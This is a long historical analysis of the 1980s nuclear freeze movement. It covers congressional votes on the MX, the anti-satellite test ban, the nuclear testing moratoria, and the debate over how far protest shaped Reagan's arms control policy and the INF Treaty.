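Opponents of the MX kept forcing votes after May 1983, and the House was almost evenly divided. In July they tried to remove $2.6 billion for the first 27 missiles and lost by 13 votes, a much narrower margin than in May, as the Christian Science Monitor's *House vote shows MX support slipping* (1983) noted. In May 1984 Nicholas Mavroules, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a one-year moratorium on buying the missile, with language in his amendment stating that this would not be a "unilateral termination" of the program. The amendment failed by six votes, according to Voteview's *98th Congress > House > Vote 631*.

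Congress restricted the money that year through the defense authorization law for fiscal 1985, which made further MX purchases depend on a presidential report and then on two successive joint resolutions of approval. Reagan won all four votes in March 1985. The last released $1.5 billion for another 21 missiles, according to the Los Angeles Times' *House Gives Final Approval for 21 More MXs, 217 to 210* (1985). In October the House removed money for 12 more and restored it the same day, according to the Los Angeles Times' *House Rejects, OKs 12 MXs*.

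| House vote | For restricting the MX | Against |
|---|---|---|
| May 1983: release development money | 186 | 239 |
| July 1983: cut money for the first 27 missiles | 207 | 220 |
| May 1984: suspend purchases | 212 | 218 |
| March 1985: release money for 21 more | 210 | 217 |
| October 1985: cut money for 12 more, first vote | 211 | 208 |
| October 1985: the same, second vote | 210 | 214 |

The missile's opponents gained 26 votes in the year after the freeze resolution and then stopped gaining. They never held a majority for more than a day. But Reagan could not count on winning every future vote, so both sides had a reason to settle.

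The settlement is in section 141 of *Public Law 99-145* (1985), the defense authorization law of November 8. It allowed no more than 12 MX missiles to be bought with that year's money, and no more than 50 to be deployed at any time in existing Minuteman silos, the underground launchers of an older missile. Reagan had planned to deploy 100. The other 50 would have carried 500 warheads, so the cap substantially restricted one part of his buildup. It didn't stop production, as a freeze would have, and the Air Force deployed all 50 that the law allowed.

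The freeze movement probably made opposition to the missile more respectable. The Christian Science Monitor's *On the MX, Congress follows public*, written during the first big fight over basing, reports that Senator Alan Simpson, a Republican from Wyoming, where the missiles were to go, attended an Episcopal church whose bishop and many members supported the freeze. A spokesman for Senator Ernest Hollings, a leading opponent of the MX, gave different reasons for the opposition in the same article. He said members of Congress wanted things to cut from the budget and doubted the basing plan.

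Those doubts explain more of the law than the freeze does. Reagan had justified the MX by saying that American silos were vulnerable, and he was now putting it in those silos. A member who wanted a stronger nuclear force could object to that as easily as one who wanted a freeze. The cap covered only missiles in existing silos and left room for more if the Air Force found a safer place for them. A freeze would also have stopped the new submarine missile, but that missile had no basing problem, and Congress placed no comparable limit on it.

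The cap has no practical effect in 2026. The Air Force retired its last MX in 2005.

### The binding freeze that failed in 1984

The Senate tabled the freeze in October 1983. That December, the campaign decided to ask Congress instead to stop funding the testing and deployment of nuclear weapons for as long as the Soviet Union also refrained from both. This would have been binding law and would not have required Reagan to negotiate, but Congress did not pass it.

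A vote on a single weapon suggests how far the House was from a binding freeze. On May 23, 1984, a week after the MX moratorium failed, Mike Lowry of Washington State offered an amendment to withhold money for buying more Pershing IIs, the intermediate-range missiles the Army was deploying in West Germany, until April 1, 1985. After that, Reagan could have released the money by telling Congress that the Soviet Union had done nothing to limit its own missiles of that kind. The House rejected the amendment, 294 to 122, according to Voteview's *98th Congress > House > Vote 645*.

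At least 156 of the 278 members who had voted for the freeze resolution did not vote for a delay of less than a year in buying the Pershing II, one of the weapons a freeze would have stopped. They could argue that NATO governments had accepted the missiles despite large protests at home, that the freeze resolution itself had allowed deployment to go ahead until there was an agreement, and that Moscow had walked out of the talks on these missiles the previous November. But a freeze through funding would have had to cover the Pershing II, and most of the House would not even postpone buying it.

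### The ban on anti-satellite tests

The ASAT ban came closest to what the campaign wanted, a halt that both countries observed, though the weapon was not nuclear. An F-15 fighter would carry a two-stage rocket to high altitude and release it, and a small homing device would then separate and ram a satellite. Reagan wanted the weapon because the Soviet Union already had one that could destroy satellites in low orbit.

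Congress first set a condition that the president could meet by himself. Under the fiscal 1985 law, the Air Force could test its ASAT weapon against an object in space only after Reagan certified, among other things, that the United States was trying in good faith to negotiate ASAT limits and that the test was necessary. Reagan did so on August 20, 1985 (Reagan Library, 1985). Twenty-four days later, the Air Force tested the weapon by destroying an American satellite 345 miles up.

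In December Congress changed the condition. Section 8097 of *Public Law 99-190* (1985) barred the use of money from "this Act or any other Act" to test the weapon against objects in space until the president certified that the Soviet Union had conducted such a test after October 3, 1985. Reagan could no longer lift the restriction by describing his own intentions, and the Soviet Union had not conducted such a test since June 1982.

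Each country now had a reason to hold back as long as the other did. Peace Magazine (1986) called the result an "ASAT freeze" and the first significant mutual constraint on the arms race since SALT II. It came about without a negotiated treaty, and it required no factory inspections because the ban covered tests in space, which other countries could watch for.

To get around the clause, which prohibited tests against objects in space, the Air Force decided to aim the missile's heat sensor at stars, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Plan to Continue ASAT Testing Reported*. It ran two such tests in 1986. They kept the program going but were a poor substitute for tests against targets, which Congress's auditors concluded were vital in GAO's *U.S. Antisatellite Program* (1986).

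Reagan objected, in the White House's *The U.S. Anti-Satellite (ASAT) Program* (1987), that the Soviet Union could stop testing with little loss because its weapon already worked, while the American one had hit a target in space only once. Opponents of the freeze had also complained that it would preserve a Soviet lead, and here the complaint had some force. Representative George Brown of California, the ban's chief sponsor, thought the Soviet system was crude and largely ineffective, and he argued that new tests would help Moscow improve it. In May 1987 the House voted 229 to 188 to continue the ban for another year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *House Backs Ban on Anti-Satellite Tests*.

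The administration gave up the program in 1988. Later that year Brown tried to make the ban indefinite, but the House refused by 205 to 197 (Los Angeles Times, *House Rejects Banning ASAT Tests in Space*). Lawrence Coughlin, a Pennsylvania Republican who had worked with Brown on the issue, said the Pentagon had canceled the weapon partly because of Congress and partly because the weapon had many development problems. The research group PLRC adds that the estimated cost had risen more than tenfold. The Air Force had planned twelve tests and more than 100 interceptors.

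Of the three laws, this one has the best claim to have stopped a weapon, and much of the evidence comes from Reagan's own report. In it, he blamed two years of congressional limits on funding and testing for holding the program back, and said any extension would prevent the United States from matching the Soviet capability. A cheaper, more reliable weapon might have survived the ban, but the ban also made it harder for the Air Force to fix the one it had.

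The evidence that freeze groups won the ban is weaker. Peace activists welcomed it and its logic resembled theirs, but Peace Magazine described it as a surprise. The ban depended on Soviet restraint, because one Soviet test in orbit would have allowed Reagan to lift it.

The ban does not restrain anyone in 2026. Congress renewed it one year at a time, and the weapon it named no longer exists. In 2008 the Navy used a different missile to shoot down a failing American satellite.

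### What the House gave up before Reykjavik

Nuclear testing was a more ambitious target. In July 1985 Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would stop its tests for five months, and he kept extending the pause until early 1987. Arms control groups wanted Congress to make the halt mutual by stopping American tests.

Opponents were unimpressed. The Heritage Foundation's *The Nuclear Test Resolution* (1985) pointed out that Moscow had stopped testing only after finishing that year's tests. It argued that the United States still needed tests to check that its warheads worked and to build communications that could survive an attack, and that nobody could verify a complete ban without far more inspection than the Soviet Union would accept.

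Both houses began with resolutions urging Reagan to reopen talks on a test ban. When he did not respond, the House tried a binding measure. On August 8, 1986, it voted 234 to 155 to stop American tests above one kiloton (a thousand tons of TNT) for nine months, provided that the Soviet Union also refrained from testing and both countries accepted monitoring. These terms come from the League of Conservation Voters' *1986 Scorecard Vote* (1986), an environmental lobby's ratings of members of Congress. The threshold and the monitoring addressed some of the concern about verification, because large explosions are easier to detect than small ones.

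The House also voted that year to make Reagan keep to the limits in SALT II. The House and the Senate, where Republicans still had a majority, were negotiating over both provisions when Reagan agreed to meet Gorbachev in Reykjavik, Iceland, that October.

House Democratic leaders dropped them just before the meeting to avoid constraining the president. In return, Reagan promised to ask the Senate to approve two treaties from the 1970s that limited underground explosions to 150 kilotons, 150 times the limit the House had voted for. The agreement left the ASAT ban in place.

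In November Reagan exceeded the SALT II limits by deploying another bomber equipped with cruise missiles. The Los Angeles Times' *House Votes to Press for Arms Pacts* reported that Democrats felt betrayed. "There's a feeling here in the Congress that our advice wasn't taken," said Norman Dicks of Washington State. The House had voted for something much stronger than advice but had then given it up.

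The House tried again in 1987. In April it passed an emergency spending bill, 208 to 178, that would have required Reagan to observe SALT II and to stop larger nuclear tests if the Soviet Union did too. Henry Hyde, who had mocked the freeze resolution four years earlier, complained that the majority was putting "leg irons around our negotiators". In May the House approved another conditional test ban, 234 to 187. Neither measure became law, and both House majorities were too small to override a veto. The Senate, now Democratic, had often passed nonbinding calls to respect SALT II but had never approved a binding requirement to do so.

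The leaders who gave way in October 1986 conceded a great deal for a small promise, but they might not have got these provisions past a Republican Senate anyway. The ASAT ban was also easier to ask for because it delayed one unfinished weapon, whereas a halt to tests above one kiloton would have disrupted warhead development throughout the arsenal. Soviet restraint had made a mutual halt plausible, but the Soviet Union resumed testing early in 1987.

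### The 1992 law on nuclear tests

By 1992 the Soviet Union, America's rival in the arms race, no longer existed. Moscow had stopped testing again in October 1990, and France followed in April 1992. The League of Conservation Voters' *Nuclear Weapons Testing Moratorium* (1992) observed that the main argument for American tests had shifted from staying ahead of the Soviets to making existing weapons safer. In the House, Mike Kopetski of Oregon proposed a one-year halt to testing.

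Mark Hatfield, who had sponsored the freeze with Kennedy ten years earlier, proposed the Senate's version with the Democrats James Exon and George Mitchell. It set a nine-month moratorium, then allowed up to 15 tests for safety and reliability over a little more than three years, and ended testing after that. The League of Conservation Voters' *Nuclear Testing Ban* records that senators adopted it on August 3 by 68 to 26, more than two thirds of those voting. The 1983 freeze amendment had received 40 votes.

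Hatfield and his allies had attached the limits on nuclear testing to the annual spending bill for energy and water projects. President George H. W. Bush opposed a test ban but wanted other things in the bill, as the Heritage Foundation's *The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty and U.S. Nuclear Disarmament* explains. One was money for a giant particle accelerator in Texas, his home state. With the presidential election a month away, he signed the bill on October 2.

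The main rule was that after September 30, 1996, "no underground test of nuclear weapons may be conducted" by the United States unless another country tested after that date. Congress did not have to renew this prohibition, unlike the ASAT ban, which applied only to one year's funding.

The United States never used its 15 permitted tests, but that was a president's decision. *The CTBT and the Origin of the Moratorium* (2021), a participant's account, reports that in February 1993, as officials prepared for the end of the moratorium's first nine months, all the national security agencies wanted to carry out the tests the law still allowed. President Clinton instead extended the moratorium that July. Three years later, in a letter printed in the Congressional Record (1996), his administration opposed a Senate amendment that would have relaxed the coming test ban.

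The movement can reasonably claim some credit for this. A halt to testing was part of Forsberg's freeze, Hatfield personally connected the two campaigns, and arms control groups had kept the proposal before Congress through the defeats of 1986 and 1987. When an opportunity came, they had a workable text and experienced sponsors. But they had both in 1987 and still lost. The biggest change since then was the end of the Cold War, which removed the rival that had justified the tests. Without that change, the bill would probably have met the same resistance as its predecessors.

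Ernest Moniz, a former energy secretary, makes a larger claim for the law in *Statement from Ernest J. Moniz on the 30th Anniversary of the U.S* (2022). He credits it with setting a precedent that prompted other countries to stop testing, and notes that only North Korea has tested since 1998. The American halt surely made it easier for other countries to continue theirs, but Moscow and Paris had stopped testing before the United States did.

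The clause is still law in 2026, but under its own terms the ban on underground tests ended when India and Pakistan tested in 1998. By the League's account, the Senate's version had named only the former Soviet states, so the Indian and Pakistani tests would not have ended the ban under that wording. The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty might have replaced the ban, but the Senate rejected it in 1999, with 48 votes in favor and 51 against.

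In December 2025, Congress moved the clause to a new place in the U.S. Code's *Testing of nuclear weapons* (2025) but kept the 1996 date, so the old foreign tests still count. A companion clause, which Congress added after 1992, does remain binding and forbids spending to maintain the ability to test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere.

Since 1998, a voluntary policy continued by successive presidents has kept American underground nuclear testing from resuming. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025) estimates that the government would need two to three years to resume after a presidential order. Donald Trump suggested in October and November 2025 that he might give one. On September 30, 2026, the NNSA, the agency responsible for the warheads, set off a chemical explosion in Nevada to improve the detection of other countries' nuclear tests (NNSA, 2026). In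 November the defense entrepreneur Palmer Luckey was still urging the government to start testing again, as Bolt (2026) reported in *Here's Why Palmer Luckey Thinks the US Needs to Start Testing Nuclear*. The 1992 law would not prevent a president from ordering a test, and Congress would need to pass a new funding restriction to stop it.

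## Evidence on whether the movement changed Reagan's policy

Reagan never accepted a freeze, and Congress never imposed one. But in December 1987 he signed a treaty eliminating a class of nuclear missiles, which few would have predicted from his first appointments. According to Wittner's *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament*, by November 1981 the administration included 32 members of the Committee on the Present Danger, among them Reagan himself. The committee had led the opposition to Carter's arms control efforts.

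Historians disagree about how much the freeze movement contributed to the change in Reagan's policy. Officials' files and memoirs are good evidence of what they feared and told one another, but weaker evidence of what they would have done without the movement.

### The White House counter-campaign

According to *The SDI* (Santese 2023), a study based partly on White House files, the administration worried more about protests in Europe than at home until the end of 1981. That changed in March 1982, when Kennedy and Hatfield introduced their freeze resolution. William Clark, the national security adviser, led the creation of an interagency body, the Nuclear Arms Control Information Policy Group. The group tried to reach frightened Americans before they became activists and convince them that Reagan's policies were the best answer to their fear. After the House vote that August, it turned to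 the states with freeze measures on the ballot.

Robert McFarlane, then Clark's deputy, told Wittner that he had chaired an interdepartmental group, presumably this one, with members from the CIA, the State Department, the Pentagon and elsewhere. He ordered them and their deputies to make at least four public appearances each within thirty days. Their stops in every city had to include a college, a drive-time radio program, a civic group and a talk show. The effort lasted about a year. McFarlane's reasons for it were that the movement could turn Congress against the weapons program and could hurt Reagan in the 1984 election.

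Officials rarely gain anything by admitting that protesters worried them, so this testimony is fairly credible, though McFarlane gave it many years later. Some records from the time are still secret. In the Reagan Library's *Nuclear Freeze/Nuclear Policy (3)* (2021), a withdrawal sheet replaces a one-page April 1982 memo about the freeze from Clark to James Baker, the chief of staff. The State Department's historians published their volume on missile defense and strategic modernization in Reagan's second term only in August 2025 (Wilson, *Power and Peril in Reagan's Last Cold War Chapter*, 2025).

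Private groups fought the freeze too. Three days before the House was due to vote in March 1983, the Counter Freeze Committee sent every member of Congress internal papers from the peace groups' weekly strategy meetings, calling them proof of illegal lobbying. The papers, now in the Reagan Library's *Nuclear Freeze (1 of 16)*, list which group would approach which member and when supporters should telephone, which looks like ordinary lobbying. When the vote was delayed, a Republican consultant congratulated the committee's chairman on stopping the freeze "in its tracks", but the House passed the resolution in May. Morton Blackwell, Reagan's liaison to conservative groups, had the committee's account in his files, so the White House knew about the effort, but this does not show that it directed the committee.

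### The charge of Soviet manipulation

At a press conference in November 1982, Reagan said there was "no question about foreign agents" being sent to help instigate and create the movement, but that the overwhelming majority of its supporters were sincere. The Christian Science Monitor's *Reagan's remarks and a rebuttal* printed a reply from Forsberg, who thought Reagan's main source was a recent Reader's Digest article, Barron's *The KGB's Magical War for 'Peace'*.

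Forsberg found three allegations in the article. The first was that the campaign held its founding conference in March 1981, a month after Brezhnev mentioned a freeze in a speech. But the Call had come out in April 1980. The second concerned two Soviet guests at the conference. Forsberg said the organizers had invited them to explain publicly how Moscow might respond, and that the guests were unenthusiastic and recommended ratifying SALT II instead. The third was that a freeze promoter from the American Friends Service Committee had attended the first meeting of the US Peace Council, a pro-Soviet group. She said he had stayed two hours to make sure his organization was not involved.

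The FBI had better evidence than Barron. Edward O'Malley, its head of counterintelligence, testified to the House Intelligence Committee in July 1982 that KGB officers had asked contacts in the peace movement to report on meetings, help plan demonstrations and hand out leaflets. The KGB also secretly gave money to the American Communist Party, whose members led the US Peace Council and helped plan the June 12 rally. O'Malley said that the World Peace Council, a Soviet front organization, had "taken a direct hand in organizing and mobilizing" the American movement. But he would not attribute the rally's large turnout to any of these groups.

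Edward Boland, the committee's chairman, said the hearings had produced no evidence that the Soviets directed, managed or manipulated the movement. A Wall Street Journal editorial called this a "see-no-evil attitude." White House staff kept the editorial, which is now in the Reagan Library's *Soviet "Active Measures" and the Freeze 1983*. Kenneth deGraffenreid, an aide on the National Security Council, thought the testimony supported Reagan but did not recommend that he say more about it.

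DeGraffenreid still drafted a talking point in case reporters asked, quoting O'Malley on the KGB but leaving out his remark about the turnout. Reagan saw the remark anyway in the longer memo that Clark sent him on January 8, 1983, preserved in the Reagan Library's *Soviet "Active Measures" and the Freeze 11/01/1982-12/31/1982*. The Michigan Daily's *Freeze movement not led by USSR* (1983) reported on a 29-page FBI report, released in March, which concluded that the Soviet Union did not "directly control or manipulate" the movement. Soviet officials had tried to influence it and had some allies in the coalition behind the New York rally. O'Malley's testimony about the World Peace Council gives some support to Reagan's claim that foreign agents had helped to create the movement, but by the FBI's own account, Soviet front groups were not the reason so many people marched.

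### The zero option, November 1981

On November 18, 1981, Reagan offered to cancel the planned deployment of 572 American intermediate-range missiles in Western Europe if the Soviet Union dismantled all of its own intermediate-range missiles, many of which were already in place.

Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense who distrusted arms control, designed this "zero option". Wittner's *The Surprising Effect of the Nuclear Freeze Movement* collects officials' recollections of why the administration adopted it. Alexander Haig, the secretary of state, objected that the Soviets would never agree and that the world would suspect a propaganda exercise. Caspar Weinberger, the defense secretary, hesitated because he was afraid they would accept. Thomas Graham of the arms control agency and Douglas MacEachin of the CIA both said that the proposal was designed to be refused so that deployment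 could go ahead. The directive that made it policy gave American negotiators no fallback position.

These accounts are from memory, but outsiders suspected the same thing at the time. Four former officials, including Robert McNamara and George Kennan, wrote in an article they sent to Reagan in April 1982 that some planners barely concealed their hope that the Soviets would refuse.

In his memoir, Reagan linked the proposal to protest, writing that it came from the politics of nuclear weapons in Western Europe, where thousands of people were demonstrating. He announced it at an hour that suited European audiences. That evening Richard Burt, a State Department official, told the British activist Mary Kaldor that the idea had come from her movement's banners.

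There is good evidence that European protest shaped the zero option, but almost none that the American freeze movement did. When Reagan proposed the zero option, the freeze had won three districts in Massachusetts, and the White House was not yet paying it much attention. Protest also does not explain why the negotiations took place, since NATO had promised in 1979 to negotiate over the missiles while preparing to deploy them.

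### START, May 1982

The case that the freeze movement changed Reagan's policy is strongest for the following spring. Kennedy and Hatfield introduced their resolution on March 10. Santese quotes a March 27 memo about START from the arms control agency to Clark, which included the idea that the decision to open the talks was "a normal incident in the process of Government". On March 31 Reagan called for dramatic reductions at a televised press conference. Time's *Congress and the White House agonize over arms control* reported that he did so partly to defuse support for a freeze. In April he said for the first time that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", and told those who protested against nuclear war that he was with them. He announced his START proposal on May 9, in a speech that followed recommendations from the first meeting of Clark's group.

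Reporters saw a connection between the movement and Reagan's policy. The columnist Joseph Harsch, in *Who Set Off the Nuclear Freeze?*, wrote that White House advisers thought serious negotiations were the only way to defuse the movement. Some of Reagan's allies thought he had gone too far. In July Terry Dolan, who ran a conservative political action committee, complained to the White House that the peace movement had co-opted the administration.

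Reagan had already promised in November 1981 to open talks on long-range weapons, but the imposition of martial law in Poland that December made it awkward to begin them. He would probably have opened them eventually, but he wanted to finish more of his buildup first. Santese argues that public pressure forced him to announce a position earlier.

This agrees with the most systematic study of the question, Knopf's *Domestic Sources of Preferences for Arms Cooperation* (1998), which used statistics and case studies to separate the effect of protest from other influences on American decisions during the Cold War. It found that protest was a significant reason for the United States to seek talks on strategic weapons. This does not imply that protesters got the agreement they wanted, and in 1982 they did not, since Reagan's proposal would have let both countries keep building new weapons.

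The movement had little effect on the weapons program itself. In July, about five weeks after the Central Park rally, Reagan declined to resume talks on a complete ban on nuclear tests or to seek ratification of two existing treaties that limited them. An end to testing was one of the freeze's central demands, and the movement was then at its largest. According to a New York Times analysis reprinted in the Reagan Library's *Nuclear Freeze (16 of 16)*, Defense and Energy Department officials wanted to keep testing to maintain confidence in existing warheads and in new designs.

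### Missile defense, March 1983

On March 23, 1983, a week after the House began debating the freeze resolution, Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, the research program known as "Star Wars". He said he hoped to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete".

Santese reads the speech as part of the administration's "peace offensive" against the movement. The date fits this reading, since the House was about to vote on both the freeze and the MX. The language also fits, because it was much closer to the activists' than to Reagan's description of the Soviet Union as an evil empire two weeks earlier. The journalist Frances FitzGerald also attributes the speech mainly to domestic politics.

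The documents are less helpful on missile defense than on START. Santese shows that Clark's group wanted Reagan to sound as worried about nuclear war as the public was, but not that it proposed missile defense. Reagan's announcement of the program surprised some of his own staff, which would be odd if an interagency group had planned it. He had also been interested in the idea for years. In 1979 he visited the underground headquarters of North American air defense and was disturbed to learn that the United States could not stop even one incoming missile. In February 1983 the Joint Chiefs of Staff recommended more work on defenses, two months after Congress refused to fund production of the MX. The freeze movement may well have influenced the timing and wording of the announcement, but Reagan's own beliefs better explain the program.

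If the movement did help bring about the speech, it hated the result. Freeze leaders thought a space-based defense would wreck arms control, but they found it hard to rally people against a research project. Gallup last polled on the freeze in September 1984 and afterwards asked about missile defense instead.

### The softer tone of January 1984

On January 16, 1984, Reagan said in a conciliatory speech that the United States and the Soviet Union had a common interest in avoiding war, and that he supported a "zero option for all nuclear arms". Several influences shaped the speech, and it is hard to separate them.

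One possible influence on Reagan's policy was European protest. New American missiles began to arrive in Europe in November 1983, after huge demonstrations, and the Soviet delegation walked out of the INF talks. George Shultz, who had succeeded Haig as secretary of state, recalled that he and Reagan felt they could not leave matters as they stood. Another possible influence was the 1984 election. Reagan's pollster, Richard Wirthlin, considered fear of nuclear war a "huge vulnerability". The freeze movement had helped to make this fear a political problem for Reagan, and Walter Mondale, his eventual opponent, supported the freeze.

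But Jack Matlock, who wrote the speech, said that when the White House recruited him in 1983, he heard that the president had decided it was time to negotiate. Reagan had other reasons for alarm that autumn. He watched an advance copy of *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, and wrote in his diary that it left him greatly depressed. In his memoir he said he was surprised to learn that many Soviet leaders were truly afraid of an American attack.

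The speech also contains the best evidence for a different view. Reagan said that America was in its strongest position in years to build a working relationship with the Soviet Union. He had always said he would rearm first and negotiate later, and by January 1984 he could believe he had rearmed.

Reagan's dislike of nuclear weapons was real and predated the freeze. He drafted the emotional ending of the speech himself, and in September he told the Soviet foreign minister in private that he dreamed of a world without nuclear weapons. Public pressure seems to have affected when he acted on this belief. *Efficacy of AI Activism* (Harrison, 2023) recounts that in 1983 Reagan told Shultz that if arms control remained an issue, perhaps he should go to see the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, and propose eliminating all nuclear weapons.

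### The INF Treaty

The zero option remained available because Reagan had proposed it publicly, and he did not expect to have to honor it soon. In March 1983 he had offered a compromise that would let each side keep an equal number of missiles, but the Soviets rejected that too.

Gorbachev was willing to accept far more than his predecessors. At Reykjavik in October 1986, he and Reagan came close to agreeing on enormous cuts, but Gorbachev insisted on limits to missile defense and Reagan refused. In February 1987 Gorbachev dropped that condition for the INF missiles. Wittner cites notes of a Politburo meeting at which Gorbachev called this a response to public opinion around the world. Antinuclear scientists had urged him to separate the two issues.

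Reagan could now hardly turn down his own proposal, and Shultz thought that backing away from it would be "political dynamite". Margaret Thatcher later admitted that she had gone along with the zero option only because she hoped the Soviets would never accept it. The Conservative Caucus took out a full-page advertisement calling the treaty appeasement. Reagan went ahead anyway, and his own convictions mattered a good deal, since a president who disliked nuclear weapons less could have found reasons to delay.

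European protest therefore helps explain why the offer was made, and Gorbachev's leadership explains why the Soviet Union accepted it. The freeze campaign had less to do with either. In 1987 it was five years past its peak and merging with another peace group, SANE.

The treaty, signed on December 8, 1987, banned all American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers, whether nuclear or conventional. The two countries had three years to destroy them. They eliminated 2,692 missiles, 1,846 Soviet and 846 American. The treaty did not cover missiles on ships and aircraft, and it let each country keep the nuclear material from its warheads.

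For this one class of weapon, the treaty did more than a freeze would have, because it removed the existing missiles as well as banning production and flight tests. It also partly resolved the old objection about verification, since each country could send inspectors to the other's missile bases and station them outside one of its missile factories. Moscow's willingness to accept these inspections was new, and opponents of the freeze had been right that nobody could count on it in 1982.

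The Senate approved the treaty by 93 to 5 on May 27, 1988, and it took effect on June 1. It was binding law, but either country could leave with six months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a cruise missile that the treaty prohibited, which Russia denied. Donald Trump gave notice in February 2019 without asking the Senate, and the treaty ended on August 2. Russia said it would not deploy such missiles unless the United States did, but it abandoned that promise in August 2025.

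### Who deserves the credit?

George H. W. Bush said in 1992 that "we didn't listen to the nuclear freeze crowd," and he credited peace through strength. Historians such as John Lewis Gaddis have taken a similar view, and there is a good argument for it. The Soviet Union had hundreds of intermediate-range missiles in place and little reason to give them up. NATO governments deployed American missiles despite the protests. In January 1985, two months before Gorbachev came to power, the Soviet government agreed to return to negotiations even though those missiles were still arriving. The final treaty required Moscow to destroy more than twice as many missiles as Washington. A freeze in 1982 would have left the Soviet missiles in place and kept the American ones out, leaving the West with much less to trade.

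This argument works better for the INF missiles than for long-range ones. Shultz told a conference in 1993 that the United States could not get its land-based missiles deployed, and that this had always been a reason to push hard for START. Frank Carlucci, a former defense secretary, said at the same conference that the difficulty with the MX had tended to drive arms control. Congress had helped cause this weakness by capping the MX, and the freeze movement deserves a little of the credit for that cap.

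Those who credit Gorbachev can point out that the zero option was American policy in 1981 and that Soviet leaders refused it both before and after American missiles arrived in Europe. When the West held firm in 1983, the Soviets walked out of the talks. The biggest change between then and 1987 was the Soviet leader. Gorbachev and his advisers have denied that American military power intimidated them into agreement. They would be unlikely to admit it if it had, but their denials are consistent with his concessions on inspections and missile defense, which went further than American pressure required.

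Wittner credits protest with much of this. He argues that it pushed Reagan to negotiate, made Congress and the NATO allies insist on negotiations, and influenced Gorbachev. In his view, the "strength" that mattered was public resistance to the arms race. The historian Henry Maar also argues in *Freeze!* that the campaign helped create the conditions in which the Cold War ended. Much of Wittner's evidence comes from Reagan's own officials, which strengthens his case. But he is writing about a worldwide movement, and his best evidence on the INF Treaty concerns Europeans, so not all of that credit belongs to Forsberg's campaign.

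*Negotiating Primacy* (2025) argues that the administration responded to the backlash by redefining "strategic stability", the idea that neither side should have a reason to strike first, to justify the policies Reagan already favored. On this view, protest changed how officials defended their goals more than it changed the goals. This fits START in 1982 very well, but it fits the INF Treaty less well, because some officials had hoped for a Soviet refusal and the United States ended up destroying its own missiles.

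### Putting a number on influence

Harrison, who was studying whether protests could slow AI development, estimated that protest had 20 to 40 percent influence on what the article calls Reagan's move towards a "nuclear freeze", and 5 to 15 percent on the treaties that followed. The article defines influence as the probability of an event with the protests minus its probability without them, so these figures are not shares of the credit. An influence of 30 percent could mean that the protests raised the chance of Reagan softening his policy from 50 to 80 percent, or from 5 to 35 percent.

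Nobody can observe the second probability, because history happened only once. The ranges, which Harrison calls confidence intervals, are personal judgments made after two to four hours of research on each case, not estimates from a sample or a statistical model. Harrison is open about this, and about having taken part in AI protests.

The numbers also depend on what counts as a change in policy. Reagan never adopted a freeze. The White House files would justify a figure above 40 percent for kinder language and an opening offer by the summer of 1982, but 20 percent looks too high for a change in which weapons he wanted to build.

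If protest affected the treaties only by changing Reagan's policy, the midpoints of the two ranges, 30 and 10 percent, imply that the change in policy made the treaties about 33 percentage points more likely (0.10 divided by 0.30). That increase is plausible, so the two estimates are consistent under this assumption. But the assumption is doubtful, since protest also worked through Congress and European governments, and perhaps through Gorbachev. Another researcher with the same sources could reasonably halve or double either estimate.

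## Testing the explanations for why so little became law

Protest probably hastened Reagan's first START proposal, but the freeze campaign won no binding law of its own while it was at its height.

Scholars and former activists have offered five explanations. Several writers hold more than one of them, but a different observation would count against each.

- A freeze needed a treaty, so it depended on a president who opposed it and on Moscow. This explains less if Congress also refused limits that it could have imposed alone.
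- Officials absorbed the demand by offering substitutes that sounded similar. It would count against this if Congress turned down binding limits in direct votes, or if the public went on preferring a freeze.
- A symbolic vote let members satisfy voters at no cost. That looks wrong if many members found the vote costly, or if those who cast it went on to support binding limits.
- Support was broad but seldom decided anyone's vote. Evidence against this would be a string of incumbents who lost their seats because they opposed a freeze.
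- The movement went into party and electoral politics, then lost energy when its candidate lost in 1984 and the danger seemed to recede. The timing would be wrong if Congress refused binding limits before the election and passed some after it.

### The treaty and the president

In *How to Save the World*, the sociologist David Meyer writes that very few people have direct influence over nuclear weapons policy. State and local officials have none, and judges and members of Congress can usually do little more than draw attention to an issue and encourage reformers in the executive branch. If he is right, the campaign spent years persuading people who could not deliver a freeze.

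Meyer distrusts memoirs and interviews with officials, because politicians rarely credit protesters for their decisions. Wittner's account of Reagan relies on both. Meyer would rather track doctrine, weapons programs, spending, negotiations and presidential rhetoric over time, and look for changes that are hard to explain without a movement. This method doesn't depend on anyone's memory, but it still requires judging what would have happened if there had been no movement.

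In *Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War*, Knopf (2018) looks back on his research into waves of protest against nuclear testing, against missile defenses in the late 1960s, and for the freeze. He found that protesters could push a government into talks and sometimes choose the subject, but had little influence on the terms once serious negotiations began. They could help again at the end if a president wanted support in getting a treaty through the Senate.

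This pattern put the freeze at a disadvantage because the freeze was a set of terms, and Reagan could enter negotiations and propose different ones.

But Congress could stop funding a weapon without a treaty. In May 1984 the House refused even to delay purchases of the Pershing II. The ban on anti-satellite tests a year and a half later shows that Congress could impose a mutual halt by itself. So the need for a treaty explains why there was no agreement with Moscow, but not why Congress refused to restrict funding.

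The president's control of negotiations may still have influenced those refusals. *Peace Movements and Policy* (Cortright, 2024) recounts that after Reagan lost a vote on the MX in late 1982, Representative Al Gore, Senator William Cohen and others offered to support the missile if the White House negotiated more seriously. Disarmament groups rejected the bargain, but the offer suggests that some members with real power over a weapon preferred to use that power to influence the talks.

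### Substitutes that sounded similar

In *Institutionalizing Dissent*, Meyer (1993) attributes the freeze movement's absorption to the design of American government. James Madison wanted to divide power so that no faction could easily take control. A movement can therefore get a hearing in many places but can get a decision in few of them. Meyer argues that this access fragments, co-opts and dissipates dissent. The freeze campaign won votes at every level from town meetings to the House, but those votes did not change what the Pentagon could buy.

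Maar's *A Force to be Reckoned With* cites memos in the Reagan Library in which some officials planned to absorb the movement. In April 1982 the White House aide Red Cavaney warned that it would be exceedingly difficult to "totally neutralize" the movement. He suggested respecting its supporters' moral convictions and countering its momentum through the press. James Cicconi, who worked for the chief of staff, argued that the administration would not co-opt any significant part of the movement unless it adopted "freeze language."

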